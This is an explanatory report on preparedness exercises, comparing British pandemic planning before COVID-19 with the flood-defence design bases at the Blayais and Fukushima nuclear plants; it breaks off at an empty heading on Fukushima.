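# Preparedness exercises and the disasters that followed them

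## What a preparedness exercise consists of

A preparedness exercise is a rehearsal or calculation that tests a plan, an organisation or a structure against an imagined event. Town councils, armies, bank regulators and nuclear engineers all run them. After a disaster, people sometimes learn that one of these bodies had worked through something similar months or years earlier, and they ask why the exercise did not help. The reason usually lies in choices the planners made about the exercise long before it began.

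Official definitions tend to be narrower than this one. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) defines an exercise in its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) as something that people carry out "through discussion or action" to develop, assess or validate plans and capabilities. That excludes the calculations that regulators require from banks, nuclear plants and oil companies. These calculations still belong in the same category, because they have the same parts as a rehearsal and can go wrong at the same points.

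### The main types

The most common type is the tabletop exercise, a discussion in which participants say what they would do as a scenario unfolds. The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) describes it as the main format for many agencies, largely because it is cheap and quick to prepare. Emergency services, ministries and companies use it to learn a plan and each other's roles.

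In a command-post exercise, headquarters staff act on simulated information and no forces move. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Definitions* quotes the US military definition, which includes the commander, the staff and the communications between headquarters. Armed forces and peacekeepers both use these exercises to practise command, and the United Nations (2019) has a handbook on running them for its mission headquarters. FEMA's civilian equivalent is the "functional exercise", in which managers respond in real time but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated.

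A field exercise deploys people and equipment. Emergency services use it to test whether crews can carry out their part of the plan, and armies use it to train units. The U.S. Army's *Training fact sheet* describes a field training exercise as a simulated tactical operation in a live training environment. FEMA calls the civilian form "full-scale", and the Cabinet Office calls it "live play". *Crisis Exercises*, a conference paper, compares the terms used by several guidance bodies and finds broad but not entirely consistent agreement.

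The remaining types are calculations. A stress test works out how an institution would fare under a prescribed shock, and judges the result against a pass mark. Bank regulators use it to see whether banks could keep lending in a deep recession. For its 2026 test the Federal Reserve (2026) prescribed a rise in US unemployment of nearly 5.5 percentage points, to a peak of 10 percent, with house prices down by about 30 percent and commercial property down by 39 percent. Its staff then feed that scenario, along with data from 32 banks, into their own models, as the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Background* (2026) explains, and the models yield each bank's losses, revenue and remaining capital. (The Cabinet Office also uses the term "stress test", but for an adversarial discussion close to a war game. The two have little in common beyond the name.)

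Nuclear engineers and their regulators decide how strong to build a plant using a design basis, the set of hazards and magnitudes that the plant must be able to withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Design-basis phenomena* lists earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes and floods as examples. Offshore oil companies in the United States have to calculate a worst-case discharge, the largest oil release that they must plan to respond to. This requirement was already in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining the volume of oil of your worst case discharge scenario* (1997), and the regulator uses the figure to check whether a company's spill plan is big enough.

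### The parts they share

Every preparedness exercise starts with someone choosing a hazard. According to Ready Scotland's *Preparing Scotland Exercise Guidance* (2018), Scotland's regional emergency planning partnerships draw on their existing plans, their assessment of local risks, and lessons from earlier incidents and exercises. FEMA's list of sources is longer and includes the conditions attached to grants. Most of these sources cover past events or hazards that someone has already listed, so a hazard missing from the risk assessment has few other ways into the exercise programme.

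Planners then turn the hazard into a scenario, which is a story or a table of numbers describing what happens and when. All the imagined events against which a plan or test is checked make up its scenario set. The set can be very small. The one that US bank regulators issued for 2026 has two members, a baseline and a "severely adverse" scenario, each specifying 28 variables such as unemployment and share prices, as regreport.info's *Agencies release stress test scenarios with 28 variables for ’26* (2026) reports. Often one member of the set matters far more than the rest, because planners size the flood wall, the stockpile or the capital cushion mainly for it. That is the reference scenario. (Whether a set covers enough of the events that could cause the harm is the problem of completeness, which needs methods of its own.)

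Planners choose the severity of an event separately from the type of hazard. A plant's design basis can include a flood but assume the wrong water height. The US Department of Energy's *Design Basis* describes the chosen values as "reference bounds of design", and anything outside those bounds is beyond design basis. The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* defines these accidents as possible sequences that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. The NRC adds that analysts do examine such sequences, to understand what a design can take. But the boundary depends on a judgement of probability, which can be wrong. British departments face the same difficulty with the reasonable worst-case scenario, the severe but plausible version of a risk that they plan against, because they must judge what counts as reasonable.

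Besides choosing a hazard and its magnitude, the planners of an exercise have to decide the time of day, the weather, how much warning there is, who is on duty, and which roads and telephones still work. Some planners use these details to make the exercise harder. In a sample scenario from the Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice* (2024), an organisation loses its computer systems on the first working day after a holiday weekend, with senior managers absent, and vandals wreck an office that night. Planners choose other details for practical reasons. The Cabinet Office advises that outdoor deployments are probably best avoided in winter, when bad weather could disrupt them, unless the exercise is meant to test extreme conditions. This is sensible for safety and cost, but it means that a crew may only ever have practised in good conditions.

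An exercise may also have a pass mark. In FEMA's model objective for an imaginary Central City, staff must issue a public alert about a hazardous material spill within 15 minutes of first being notified. Under the standard in the NRC's *Design-basis accident*, a nuclear plant must withstand the accident without losing the systems needed to protect public health and safety. Bank stress tests measure capital. Tabletop exercises often have no such threshold, and according to the Cabinet Office's sample report on one, the exercise did not test anybody's competence. Even so, the organisers decide what observers will look at, so anything they leave out is not measured.

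Most exercises also include a claim about capacity to respond. A participant in a tabletop exercise may say that six ambulances will arrive, but the exercise doesn't test whether they would. Offshore operators make the same kind of claim on paper when they list their oil-recovery equipment. The Code of Federal Regulations requires them to count that equipment at 20 percent efficiency, to allow for darkness, rough seas and the state of the oil, unless they can support a different figure with evidence, and the regulator may require performance tests. Field exercises come closest to demonstrating capacity, at least for the crews and machines that take part. The Cabinet Office's adversarial discussion is a cheaper check, in which one group of players represents the hazard and disputes the others' account of how they would cope.

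The last step is follow-up. FEMA expects a report after each exercise and an improvement plan with corrective actions. The Cabinet Office asks organisations to implement improvements "or at least track the effort to do so", which concedes that some findings will not be acted on. Follow-up still depends on someone's decision when the exercise is a calculation whose result can feed straight into a binding number. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications* (2026) describes the results as one input to the capital requirements of large banks, but in February 2026 the Federal Reserve's Board voted to leave the current stress-related requirements in place until 2027 so that it could first take account of public comments on its models.

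### Prediction, training and finding weaknesses

People praise or blame exercises for three different things: predicting an event, training the participants, and finding weaknesses in a plan.

Organisers mostly deny that their exercises are predictions. The UK government's *Exercise guidance good practice*, on rehearsing disruptions to an organisation's work, lists validation, training and testing as the main purposes. The Cabinet Office writes that exercising "is not about predicting the future in an exact way", and the Federal Reserve attaches a similar warning to its scenarios. These disclaimers are fair up to a point, since nobody at the Federal Reserve expects unemployment to peak at exactly 10 percent. But whoever picks a hazard and a severity has judged what could plausibly happen and what is too remote to rehearse, and it is reasonable to hold them to that judgement afterwards.

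The aims of training people and finding weaknesses can conflict. FEMA's controllers work from a master list of scripted events, which keeps players within set boundaries and makes sure the exercise reaches all of its objectives. The Cabinet Office lets controllers correct or stop unrealistic play, but warns that too much management can stifle learning. When controllers steer a group back on course, the group gets its full day of practice, but the record may omit the moment when the plan failed. A smooth day is a poor result for anyone looking for weaknesses, and the Cabinet Office suggests that an exercise that demonstrates a perfect plan has wasted the chance to test something else.

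So an exercise can succeed at one purpose and fail at another. One finding in the Cabinet Office's sample report on a cyber attack is that the emergency communication system did not reach all staff. That would be worth knowing before a flood or a fire, even if no cyber attack ever came. Conversely, planners might describe next year's disaster almost exactly but change nothing after discussing it.

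### Five questions to ask after a disaster

This is why "they anticipated it" has no simple yes or no. Planners may have foreseen the type of event but not its size, or its size but not the loss of the telephones. Five questions help to separate these:

1. Was the kind of hazard right?
2. Was the severity high enough?
3. Did the assumptions hold?
4. Did the test measure what later failed?
5. Did anyone act on the findings?

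The list was made for this report to compare cases. It is not an established scale, and the answers do not add up to a score. The fourth question covers the claimed capacity as well as the pass mark, because capacity that nobody measured is often missing when disaster strikes. The questions do not settle how impressive a match between an exercise and a disaster is, which depends partly on how many other scenarios the same people had rehearsed.

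An invented town of 9,000 people lies on a river, some way downstream of a dam. One spring, its officials hold a command-post exercise for a river flood. The next year, the dam bursts on a dry night.

| Question | In the rehearsal | On the night | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | River flood after three days of rain | Flood from a burst dam | Partly |
| Severity | 1 metre of water, 400 homes | 3 metres of water, 1,500 homes | No |
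| Assumptions | 12 hours' warning, daylight, bridge open | Water arrives after 50 minutes, in the dark, and destroys the bridge | No |
| Measurement | Time from first alert to last household warned: target 4 hours, result 3 hours 10 minutes | First alert reaches the town 35 minutes after the breach | No |
| Findings | Care-home phone list out of date; rest centre on low ground | Phone list corrected; rest centre never moved | Partly |

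In the first row, the officials were right if the hazard is described broadly as "a flood", but wrong if it is described as "a dam failure". A practical way to choose between these descriptions is to ask whether the difference mattered to the plan. Here it did, because the alarm relied on rainfall forecasts and there had been no rain.

The fourth row is the easiest to overlook. The town had easily beaten its target in the rehearsal, but the clock started when the first alert came in. On the night of the disaster, things went wrong before that point. Nobody at the dam had the number of the town's duty officer, and the first call came from a farmer upstream. FEMA's model objective for Central City also starts its 15 minutes at the first alert, so a city could meet the objective every year without learning whether anyone would notify it.

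The findings had mixed results. With the corrected list, officials reached the care homes in the 15 minutes they had left, and staff moved the residents upstairs. But the town's leaflets sent people to a rest centre that officials had known for a year was on low ground. Sixty people went there, and boats had to rescue them from the roof.

A newspaper could truthfully report that the town had rehearsed a flood the year before, or that it had no plan for the dam, but readers wouldn't learn much from either headline about what to change. If the planners had written a burst dam into the scenario but kept the twelve hours' warning, the daylight and the bridge, the exercise would clearly have covered the right hazard, yet the town would have been hardly any safer. Rehearsing a chlorine leak at night and without notice might have done more good, even though the hazard was wrong, because someone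 would have had to ask who calls the duty officer.

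## Choosing the hazard: why Britain rehearsed influenza before COVID-19

From 2005 until COVID-19 emerged, British officials consistently ranked an influenza pandemic as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. The pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus, and by June 2023 the official count of UK deaths involving COVID-19 had passed 225,000. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry that she chairs, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials had also listed coronavirus outbreaks as a risk and rehearsed them more than once, but they made the mistake, mostly, of underestimating how large such outbreaks could get.

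### From many epidemics to one scenario

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, compiled the national assessments. Until 2019 it kept two, one covering domestic emergencies over the next five years and the other covering wider threats to national security over the next twenty. Infectious disease generally went into the five-year assessment. The Department of Health (since 2018 the Department of Health and Social Care) designed the disease scenarios.

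Because nobody can write a separate plan for every possible germ, the Secretariat grouped similar risks and chose one reasonable worst-case scenario to represent each group. In 2014 and 2016, officials left out any scenario with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. Each scenario also had to represent the consequences of its group well enough for planners to use. The two scenarios for infectious disease in humans were pandemic influenza and "emerging infectious disease", which stood for anything new that was not influenza.

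For influenza, officials assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 percent of those people would die. In the 2019 assessment that meant 32.8 million people ill, and 2.5 percent of 32.8 million is 820,000 deaths. For the other scenario they took their numbers from SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774 of them, none in Britain. Hallett sets the results of three successive assessments side by side:

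| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 50% of the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million (50%) | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million (50%) | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2019 the larger death toll was 4,100 times the smaller one, and there was nothing in between. COVID-19 landed in the gap. Its official UK toll by mid-2023 was a little over a quarter of the influenza figure and more than a thousand times the figure for an emerging disease. (The comparison with influenza is rough, because the 820,000 assumes no countermeasures and the COVID-19 toll came after lockdowns and vaccines.)

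Scientific advice did not require this gap. The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, whose February 2013 advice informed the 2014 and 2016 scenarios, had called a new infection of this sort likely but said it could not estimate its likelihood any further, or its impact. The department used SARS to estimate the impact and arrived at 200 deaths. Hallett calls the use of SARS as the sole basis a significant error. SARS was a poor guide to the upper end of the range because, unlike COVID-19, it had not spread widely through people without symptoms. Such spread makes contact tracing much harder.

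The two scenarios also differed in what they assumed about the response. Officials left countermeasures out of the influenza figures because they thought the effects were too hard to predict. In the 2019 scenario for an emerging disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Hallett infers that they assumed the same in earlier editions, because the numbers were similar. Planners therefore associated tracing with outbreaks of a few thousand cases. The list did not include a scenario in which a new virus reached pandemic scale but tracing and isolation might still have slowed it.

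The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland could have noticed this, but they mostly copied the UK government's method and so missed it too. Scottish officials published their own assessment in 2018 by replacing the UK population figures with Scottish ones. The Welsh Government relied on the UK document, and Northern Ireland did not update its own assessment between 2013 and January 2020.

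### The strategy that followed

Because influenza was the only scenario of pandemic size, it became the reference scenario for any large emergency. The Department of Health published the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* in November 2011, after the mild "swine flu" pandemic of 2009, and it was still the only UK-wide pandemic strategy when COVID-19 arrived. The strategy used the same assumptions that 50 percent of people would fall ill and 2.5 percent of those would die. It projected that between 1 and 4 percent of the sick would need hospital care. The country was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as fifteen weeks, perhaps half of them in the three worst weeks.

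This is what officials meant when they called the UK well prepared. Hallett points out that the country was supposed to be able to manage that many deaths, not to prevent them. Planners aimed no higher because they thought it almost certainly impossible to contain a new virus in the country where it started or on its arrival in Britain, and they did not trust local measures to delay its spread. On those assumptions, there was little point in paying for a large tracing system.

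Epidemiologists distinguish between mitigating an epidemic and suppressing it. Mitigation delays and lowers the peak so that hospitals can keep up, but a similar number of people eventually catch the disease. Suppression aims to reduce infections until the epidemic shrinks. The UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011 called the effectiveness of mitigation "not certain" and did not mention suppression. Under the strategy, the government would encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives and rely on voluntary compliance with its advice, using compulsion only in extreme circumstances. Matt Hancock, health secretary from July 2018 to June 2021, told the Inquiry that this was deliberate policy, which the government had reaffirmed as recently as 2017.

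Other parts of government shared these assumptions. George Osborne, chancellor of the exchequer until 2016, testified that the Treasury had not planned for asking the whole population to stay at home for months, because nobody thought this possible until China did it in 2020. So no one had estimated the cost. The economy shrank by 25 percent between February and April 2020, and a later government board attributed part of that fall to lockdown. Emma Reed, who became the health department's director of emergency preparedness in February 2018, said nobody had discussed quarantine or track and trace with her.

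After the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, NHS England set up a specialist programme for what it calls high consequence infectious diseases. Its four centres for airborne infections routinely provided two beds each. The programme worked on tracing and isolation for small numbers of patients, while separate committees planned for influenza. Hallett found no good explanation for why the two had so little to do with each other. She argues that officials could have made the tracing system scalable if they had considered them together.

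The 2011 strategy said that planners could adapt the influenza plans to another disease such as SARS, an idea known by the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything". Successive risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 also stated that the department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked to see it, but the government disclosed no such plan, and Hallett is not satisfied that one ever existed. She did receive an interim SARS plan from the Health Protection Agency, dated December 2003, and a 2014 plan for a related virus that Public Health England had marked as an internal document.

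When COVID-19 came, ministers effectively abandoned the influenza strategy rather than adapting it. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that officials improvised lockdown, with no guidelines on when to use it and no clear idea of what it would achieve.

### Cygnus and Alice

Officials held two revealing rehearsals in 2016, one for each scenario on the list.

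Exercise Cygnus, held in October, was a three-day command-post exercise set in the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. More than 900 people took part, from ministries, the health service and local emergency planning bodies. Public Health England, which ran it for the Department of Health, concluded that the UK's plans, policies and capability could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. Its report made 22 recommendations. The number counted as completed varies by nation and by the date of the count. None of them led to a new strategy, and officials did not update the 2011 strategy with lessons from any exercise held after its publication.

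The finding suggests that planning for "the wrong pandemic" does not fully explain why Britain was unprepared for COVID-19. Cygnus tested the plans against the hazard and scale that planners expected, and the plans still fell short. Britain would also have been unready for a severe influenza pandemic in 2020.

Exercise Alice took place in London in February and dealt with MERS, a coronavirus that people can catch from camels and that has killed about a third of those known to have had it. In 2015 a traveller returning from the Middle East had carried it to South Korea, where it spread through hospitals. The Alice scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. The organisers wanted to test readiness for a "large-scale" outbreak, not a pandemic.

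The participants included staff from NHS England, Public Health England and the Department of Health, and they asked how South Korea had coped. They heard that it had quarantined about 17,000 people and screened travellers' temperatures at the border. They then discussed at length whether Britain should ask or force exposed people to isolate, whether it could put them in hotels, and what the law allowed. One suggestion was to ask people to stay at home, with daily contact from health protection staff. The group also agreed that handling the first stage of an outbreak would require trained staff with enough protective equipment, and enough beds.

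Hallett lists some of the twelve actions that came out of the day, including a diagnostic test for MERS with a plan to scale it up, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation for different groups of contacts. Ministers had to settle similar questions in a hurry four years later.

The work on quarantine was not incorporated into national planning. Reed, who took over emergency preparedness two years after Exercise Alice, knew of no conversations about self-isolation, mass quarantine or border closures. The 2011 strategy was never updated to reflect the experience of MERS, and the government could not show the Inquiry a UK-wide plan for the disease.

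In June 2003, after the first British SARS case, officials held Exercise Shipshape, which drew attention to protective equipment, contact tracing and quarantine, border health checks, spare hospital capacity and the lack of a strategy for care homes. That December, Exercise Goliath in Northern Ireland showed that planners needed to talk more about preventing a virus's initial spread, not only about its effects. Thirteen years later, participants in Exercise Alice were still asking for enough protective equipment, and observed that the better infection control learned from Ebola had not become routine.

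The contrast between the two 2016 exercises is good evidence that the choice of hazard matters. Participants in Alice, which rehearsed a MERS outbreak, talked about quarantine because a country had just used it against MERS. Those in Cygnus had much less reason to, since the exercise began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, when any chance of containing it had passed. Nobody rehearsed a coronavirus pandemic on the scale of the one in Cygnus, which is what Britain faced with COVID-19.

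### The case for planning around influenza

The historical record supported the officials' choice of influenza. In Hallett's table of past epidemics, influenza viruses caused the worldwide outbreaks that began in 1918, 1957, 1968, 1977 and 2009. The one that began in 1889 may have been influenza or a coronavirus. SARS and MERS had each killed fewer than 900 people. When Hancock became health secretary, officials told him that an influenza pandemic had about a 3 percent chance of starting in any year, based on three in the twentieth century. That is roughly one in four over a decade. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that influenza was the biggest predictable threat among pathogens, and remains so today. Hallett accepts that prioritising influenza was understandable and that it was rational to list a smaller outbreak like SARS as well.

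This is a convincing defence of putting influenza first, but a much weaker one of treating everything else as small. The likelihood of influenza has no bearing on how many people a new coronavirus might kill, a question the expert committee had left open. Two former government chief scientific advisers, Mark Walport and Patrick Vallance, told the Inquiry that the focus on likelihood had been a mistake. In a review that the Secretariat commissioned in 2021, the Royal Academy of Engineering also recommended that officials set priorities mainly by impact and their own readiness, because likelihood is hard to estimate with confidence.

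Katharine Hammond, who ran the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, argued that nobody can reasonably plan for everything, so the UK used its assessments to identify the capabilities it would need and relied on adapting them quickly. She thought that developing multiple pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff and money than her unit had.

Whether Hammond's worry about resources is justified depends on how much more planning one thinks was needed. Filling the gap in the table would have taken one more scenario, a new respiratory virus that reached pandemic scale, and it is hard to believe that the Cabinet Office could not have managed that. Hallett wants much more. She says the strategy should have covered diseases with fatality ratios from 0.01 percent to 10 percent and beyond, and that a new strategy should set out the costs, benefits and side effects of each possible response. Hammond's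 worry is a fair objection to a programme of that size, unless planners have a systematic way of choosing which scenarios to work through.

Some of the influenza planning was still useful. Advice about washing hands and avoiding close contact applies to most respiratory infections, and a hospital that has planned for a surge of patients can use that plan whichever virus makes them ill. Hallett commends the 2011 strategy for recognising that the damage would depend on the disease, the capacity of services and how the public behaved. But influenza vaccines and antivirals do not work against a coronavirus, and influenza planners had not expected to need what the country most obviously lacked in early 2020, such as large-scale testing and tracing. Woolhouse concluded that assuming the same response would suit either virus "did not work out well in practice".

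Hancock argued that critics were focusing on the wrong error, and that planning to cope with a disaster instead of preventing one did far more harm than choosing influenza over a coronavirus. He had an interest in saying so, because he had been responsible for the strategy for a year and a half before the pandemic, and Hallett names him among those at fault for leaving it unexamined. But he has a point, because a plan that didn't consider suppression would have been poor for a severe new influenza too. Whitty said he "half" agreed with Hancock, but added that it was sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails.

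The two errors are hard to separate, though. Planners settled for coping largely because they believed that nobody could contain pandemic influenza. If the list had also included a coronavirus pandemic, they would have had to ask whether that could be contained, and the evidence from SARS suggested that it could. The Health Protection Agency had reported in 2005 that tracing, quarantine and voluntary home isolation had controlled SARS even without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment. This would not have guaranteed success against COVID-19, which spreads more easily, but it would have been a reason to have the capacity for containment and to try it.

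Several government departments told the Inquiry that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. Hallett rejects this, arguing that SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Her conclusion deserves some caution, because an inquiry looks for warnings after the disaster has happened, when hindsight bias makes the disaster seem more foreseeable than it was. But some of the warnings she cites do predate the pandemic. In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, wrote that nobody should assume a further SARS outbreak would be controllable. The World Health Organization included the SARS and MERS viruses on its 2017 list for urgent research, and a year later it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown infection that might cause the next pandemic.

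Those documents support her about the type of event. They don't show that anyone foresaw national lockdowns, and her argument is weaker if she expects planners to have costed a measure that no country had yet tried on that scale. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu in 2010, had already expressed unease about reasonable worst-case scenarios because people might read them as predictions. Something similar happened with the SARS-based scenario, when planners came to treat its 200 deaths as a limit.

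### Pegasus and the new strategy

Hallett made ten recommendations in July 2024. She wanted governments to stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios, assess a wider range, and consider prevention. She also asked for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and for governments to publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six.

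The Cabinet Office had already begun to change its scenarios. The 2022 national assessment contained more generic scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases, a change Hallett welcomed but considered unfinished. Governments responded formally to her report in January 2025, and the Scottish Government (2026) promised in its response to join a UK-wide exercise that autumn. By June 2025 the UK Government (2025) had marked one of the ten recommendations as closed, the one on publishing regular reports about preparedness.

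The exercise, Pegasus, was the largest pandemic exercise in UK history and involved every government department, the devolved governments and local emergency planning bodies, according to *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, a news item from HEFMA, an association of health estates managers. Participants worked through the emergence, containment and mitigation of an outbreak on three core days in September and October 2025. The virus was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

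An enterovirus is neither influenza nor a coronavirus, so choosing one spared the participants from simply repeating 2020. The containment day also let them practise a stage that Cygnus had skipped. The exercise still covered only one disease, though ministers told Parliament that its lessons would apply across a range of diseases and routes of transmission (UK Parliament, *Pandemic Preparedness*, 2025). That may well be true of lessons about who is in charge or how data moves between agencies. It is less obvious for protective equipment or testing, and officials said much the same about influenza before 2020.

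Planners show some sign of having learned this lesson. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* describes a new response plan that officials are organising by route of transmission, starting with respiratory and airborne disease. Such a plan would apply to both a coronavirus and influenza, so planners would not have to guess which comes next.

The government published a new pandemic strategy on 25 March 2026, with aims running to 2030, according to the Association of Directors of Public Health's *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026). It replaces the 2011 document, and HEFMA puts the investment at about £1 billion. Its measures include a greater ability to roll out testing to the whole population, according to Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy*, which addresses one of the gaps left by the influenza scenario.

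The organisation of government has changed less. Hallett wanted to abolish the system in which one "lead" department prepares for each type of emergency, because a pandemic affects every department. In December 2025 a health minister said that the UK still used this system and that her department led on pandemics (Parallel Parliament, *Disease Control*, 2025).

The results of Pegasus are also slow to appear. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* draws on early findings from the exercise, but the full report isn't due until winter 2026, about a year after the last of the three core days. Officials can fairly reply that the three months don't start until the exercise is over, and a minister told the Lords in January that a final phase on recovery would follow in the summer (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But the government has already set its strategy for the period to 2030, and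 outsiders can't yet check it against the full findings.

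## Setting the severity: flood protection at Blayais and Fukushima

The nuclear plants at Blayais, in south-western France, and Fukushima Daiichi, in north-eastern Japan, had defences against flooding from the sea. Unlike the British officials who planned in detail for the wrong virus, the plants' designers had planned for the right hazard, but they underestimated how high the water could rise. At Blayais, a storm in December 1999 flooded safety equipment at two reactors, and the plant recovered within days. At Fukushima, a tsunami in March 2011 cut off the power, and three reactors suffered severe damage. In both cases, the operator had already calculated that water could rise above the plant's defences.

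### How the French rule sets a water level

French regulators issued their flood rule, RFS I.2.e, on 12 April 1984. It tells engineers how to calculate the water level for a plant's design basis. An estuary plant can flood from the river or from the sea, so engineers work out three combinations and use whichever gives the highest level. ASN's *Complementary safety assessments*, a review by France's nuclear safety authority, sets them out:

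| Combination | River | Sea |
|---|---|---|
| River flood | Thousand-year flood | Tide of coefficient 120 |
| Dam failure | Largest known flood, or the hundred-year flood if higher, plus collapse of the most damaging dam | Tide of coefficient 70 |
| Marine surge | No flood added | Thousand-year surge on a tide of coefficient 120 |

The coefficient measures the size of a tide. The rule treats 120 as the maximum and 70 as an average tide.

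A surge is the extra height that wind and low air pressure add to the tide. To estimate the thousand-year surge, engineers subtract the predicted tide from each reading at a nearby gauge, select the surges above a threshold, and extend their statistical pattern to a surge that occurs on average once in 1,000 years. In *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants* (2007), Vial and Rebour of IRSN, the institute that advised the regulator, put this surge at about 2 metres for French sites. The platform under the plant must stand at least as high as the tide and surge together, and the operator must seal any openings below it that lead to safety equipment. Operators of plants that predated the rule and stood too low had to seal the openings and propose other protection.

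In the discussions before 1984, experts had pointed out that French data could not support an estimate of anything rarer than a thousand-year event. Combining events was a way around this limit, because a thousand-year surge on top of a very high tide must be rarer than the surge alone, though nobody calculated how much rarer. River plants have no tide to add, so engineers increase the thousand-year flow by 15 percent, which gives a flood roughly ten times less frequent.

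### The flood at Blayais

Blayais has four reactors on swampy ground beside the Gironde estuary. The sea affects water levels there more than the river does, so the operator, Électricité de France (EDF), used the method for coastal sites. The platform stands 4.5 metres above the French reference sea level. When EDF later applied the 1984 rule, it added a dyke 5.2 metres high along the estuary and 4.75 metres high on the other sides. In the late 1990s EDF's engineers found that the dyke was still too low, and the company scheduled work for 2002 to raise it to 5.7 metres.

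The storm arrived on the evening of 27 December 1999, with winds of around 180 to 200 kilometres per hour. According to *Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?* (Miyasaka, 2021), the plant lost its 225-kilovolt supply at 7:30 pm, and Units 2 and 4 also lost their 400-kilovolt lines, so emergency diesel generators had to take over. Two hours later, water began to wash over the dyke. The wind had raised waves of 1.5 to 2 metres on top of the surge in the estuary. The rule did not include waves, and these were three to four times as high as the extra half metre EDF had planned.

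Vial and Rebour estimate that 100,000 cubic metres of water flooded the area around Units 1 and 2. The water was only about 30 centimetres deep in the north-west corner of the site, but much of it ran into cable trenches whose covers were not watertight. It filled the galleries beneath, burst open a fire door into the electrical building of Unit 1, and spread from there to the basements of both units.

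In Unit 1, flooding disabled the motors of one of the two independent sets of pumps for essential service water, which cools safety equipment. The other set was sufficient. Both units also lost their low-pressure safety injection and containment spray pumps, which are mainly used if the reactor's cooling circuit breaks. Water in other rooms disabled some electrical switchboards. Flooded roads and fallen trees blocked access to the site until about 2 am.

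No cooling circuit broke that night. The operators cooled the reactors through their steam generators and restored the service water system by the afternoon of 30 December.

### Revising the hazards for every French site

From March 2000, EDF, the regulator and IRSN reconsidered the flood risk at all 19 French nuclear sites. They listed everything that could cause a flood, however rare in France, then removed anything that a site's geography ruled out or that another item already covered. Thirteen phenomena remained. Five were already in the 1984 rule: river floods, dam failures, tides, storm surges and tsunamis. The eight additions included waves at sea, waves on rivers and channels, two kinds of rainfall, rising groundwater and burst pipes.

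The reviewers turned these into 21 hazards, some of them combinations. For coastal and estuary sites, they added hundred-year wind waves to the full design level, because the same storm causes both the surge and the waves. For river sites, they added these waves only to the thousand-year flood without its 15 percent margin, because river floods and gales are not directly connected. They chose the combinations by expert judgement and did not assign them probabilities.

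Ten of the 19 sites turned out to be vulnerable to water on the main platform. Nine could lose their outside power supply and eight could lose road access. EDF sealed the basements of every plant, and built or strengthened dykes and walls where needed. It also introduced warning systems and rewrote emergency procedures that had generally assumed trouble at only one reactor at a time. Miyasaka adds that EDF now planned for a power cut of three days instead of one. The review was complete by 2007, and ASN gave EDF until 2014, fifteen years after the storm, to finish the work.

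### What a thousand-year level means for twenty sites

Suppose that the water at one site exceeds a certain level on average once in 1,000 years. The chance of this in any one year is 0.1 percent. The chance that it never happens in 40 years, about the working life of a plant, is 0.999 multiplied by itself 40 times:

0.999^40 = 0.961

So there is about a 4 percent chance of at least one such flood. If 20 independent sites each run for 40 years, there are 800 chances for it to happen:

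0.999^800 = 0.449

That leaves a 55 percent chance that at least one site will see water above its thousand-year level. Engineers at each plant could fairly call the event remote, while a regulator responsible for all twenty should expect it. (Such a flood need not cause an accident, because a plant may have some margin left.)

France has since adopted a stricter target. *New French guide for the protection of nuclear facilities against external flooding* (2014) explains that the guide ASN published in April 2013 defines 11 flood situations, each with a target frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year after allowing for uncertainty. For any one of those situations, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.4 percent for one site and 7.7 percent for twenty.

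The figure of 55 percent assumes that sites flood independently, but neighbouring plants share storms and tsunamis. If all twenty sites always flooded together, the chance of any flood over the 40 years would fall to 4 percent, but that flood would reach every plant. The average number of sites flooded would be about 0.8 either way. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of a flood somewhere and understates the chance of many at once, when every plant needs the same pumps, crews and roads. The Japanese earthquake and tsunami of 2011 struck fourteen reactors at four sites.

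The same mistake can also affect many sites. If a rule leaves out something important, such as waves, the supposed thousand-year level may really be a hundred-year level at every plant that uses the rule. The chance of exceeding it in 40 years is then 33 percent at one site and almost 100 percent for at least one of twenty. This appears to be the more serious problem, since the review after the Blayais flood found weaknesses at more than half of France's sites.

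### Fukushima's successive estimates

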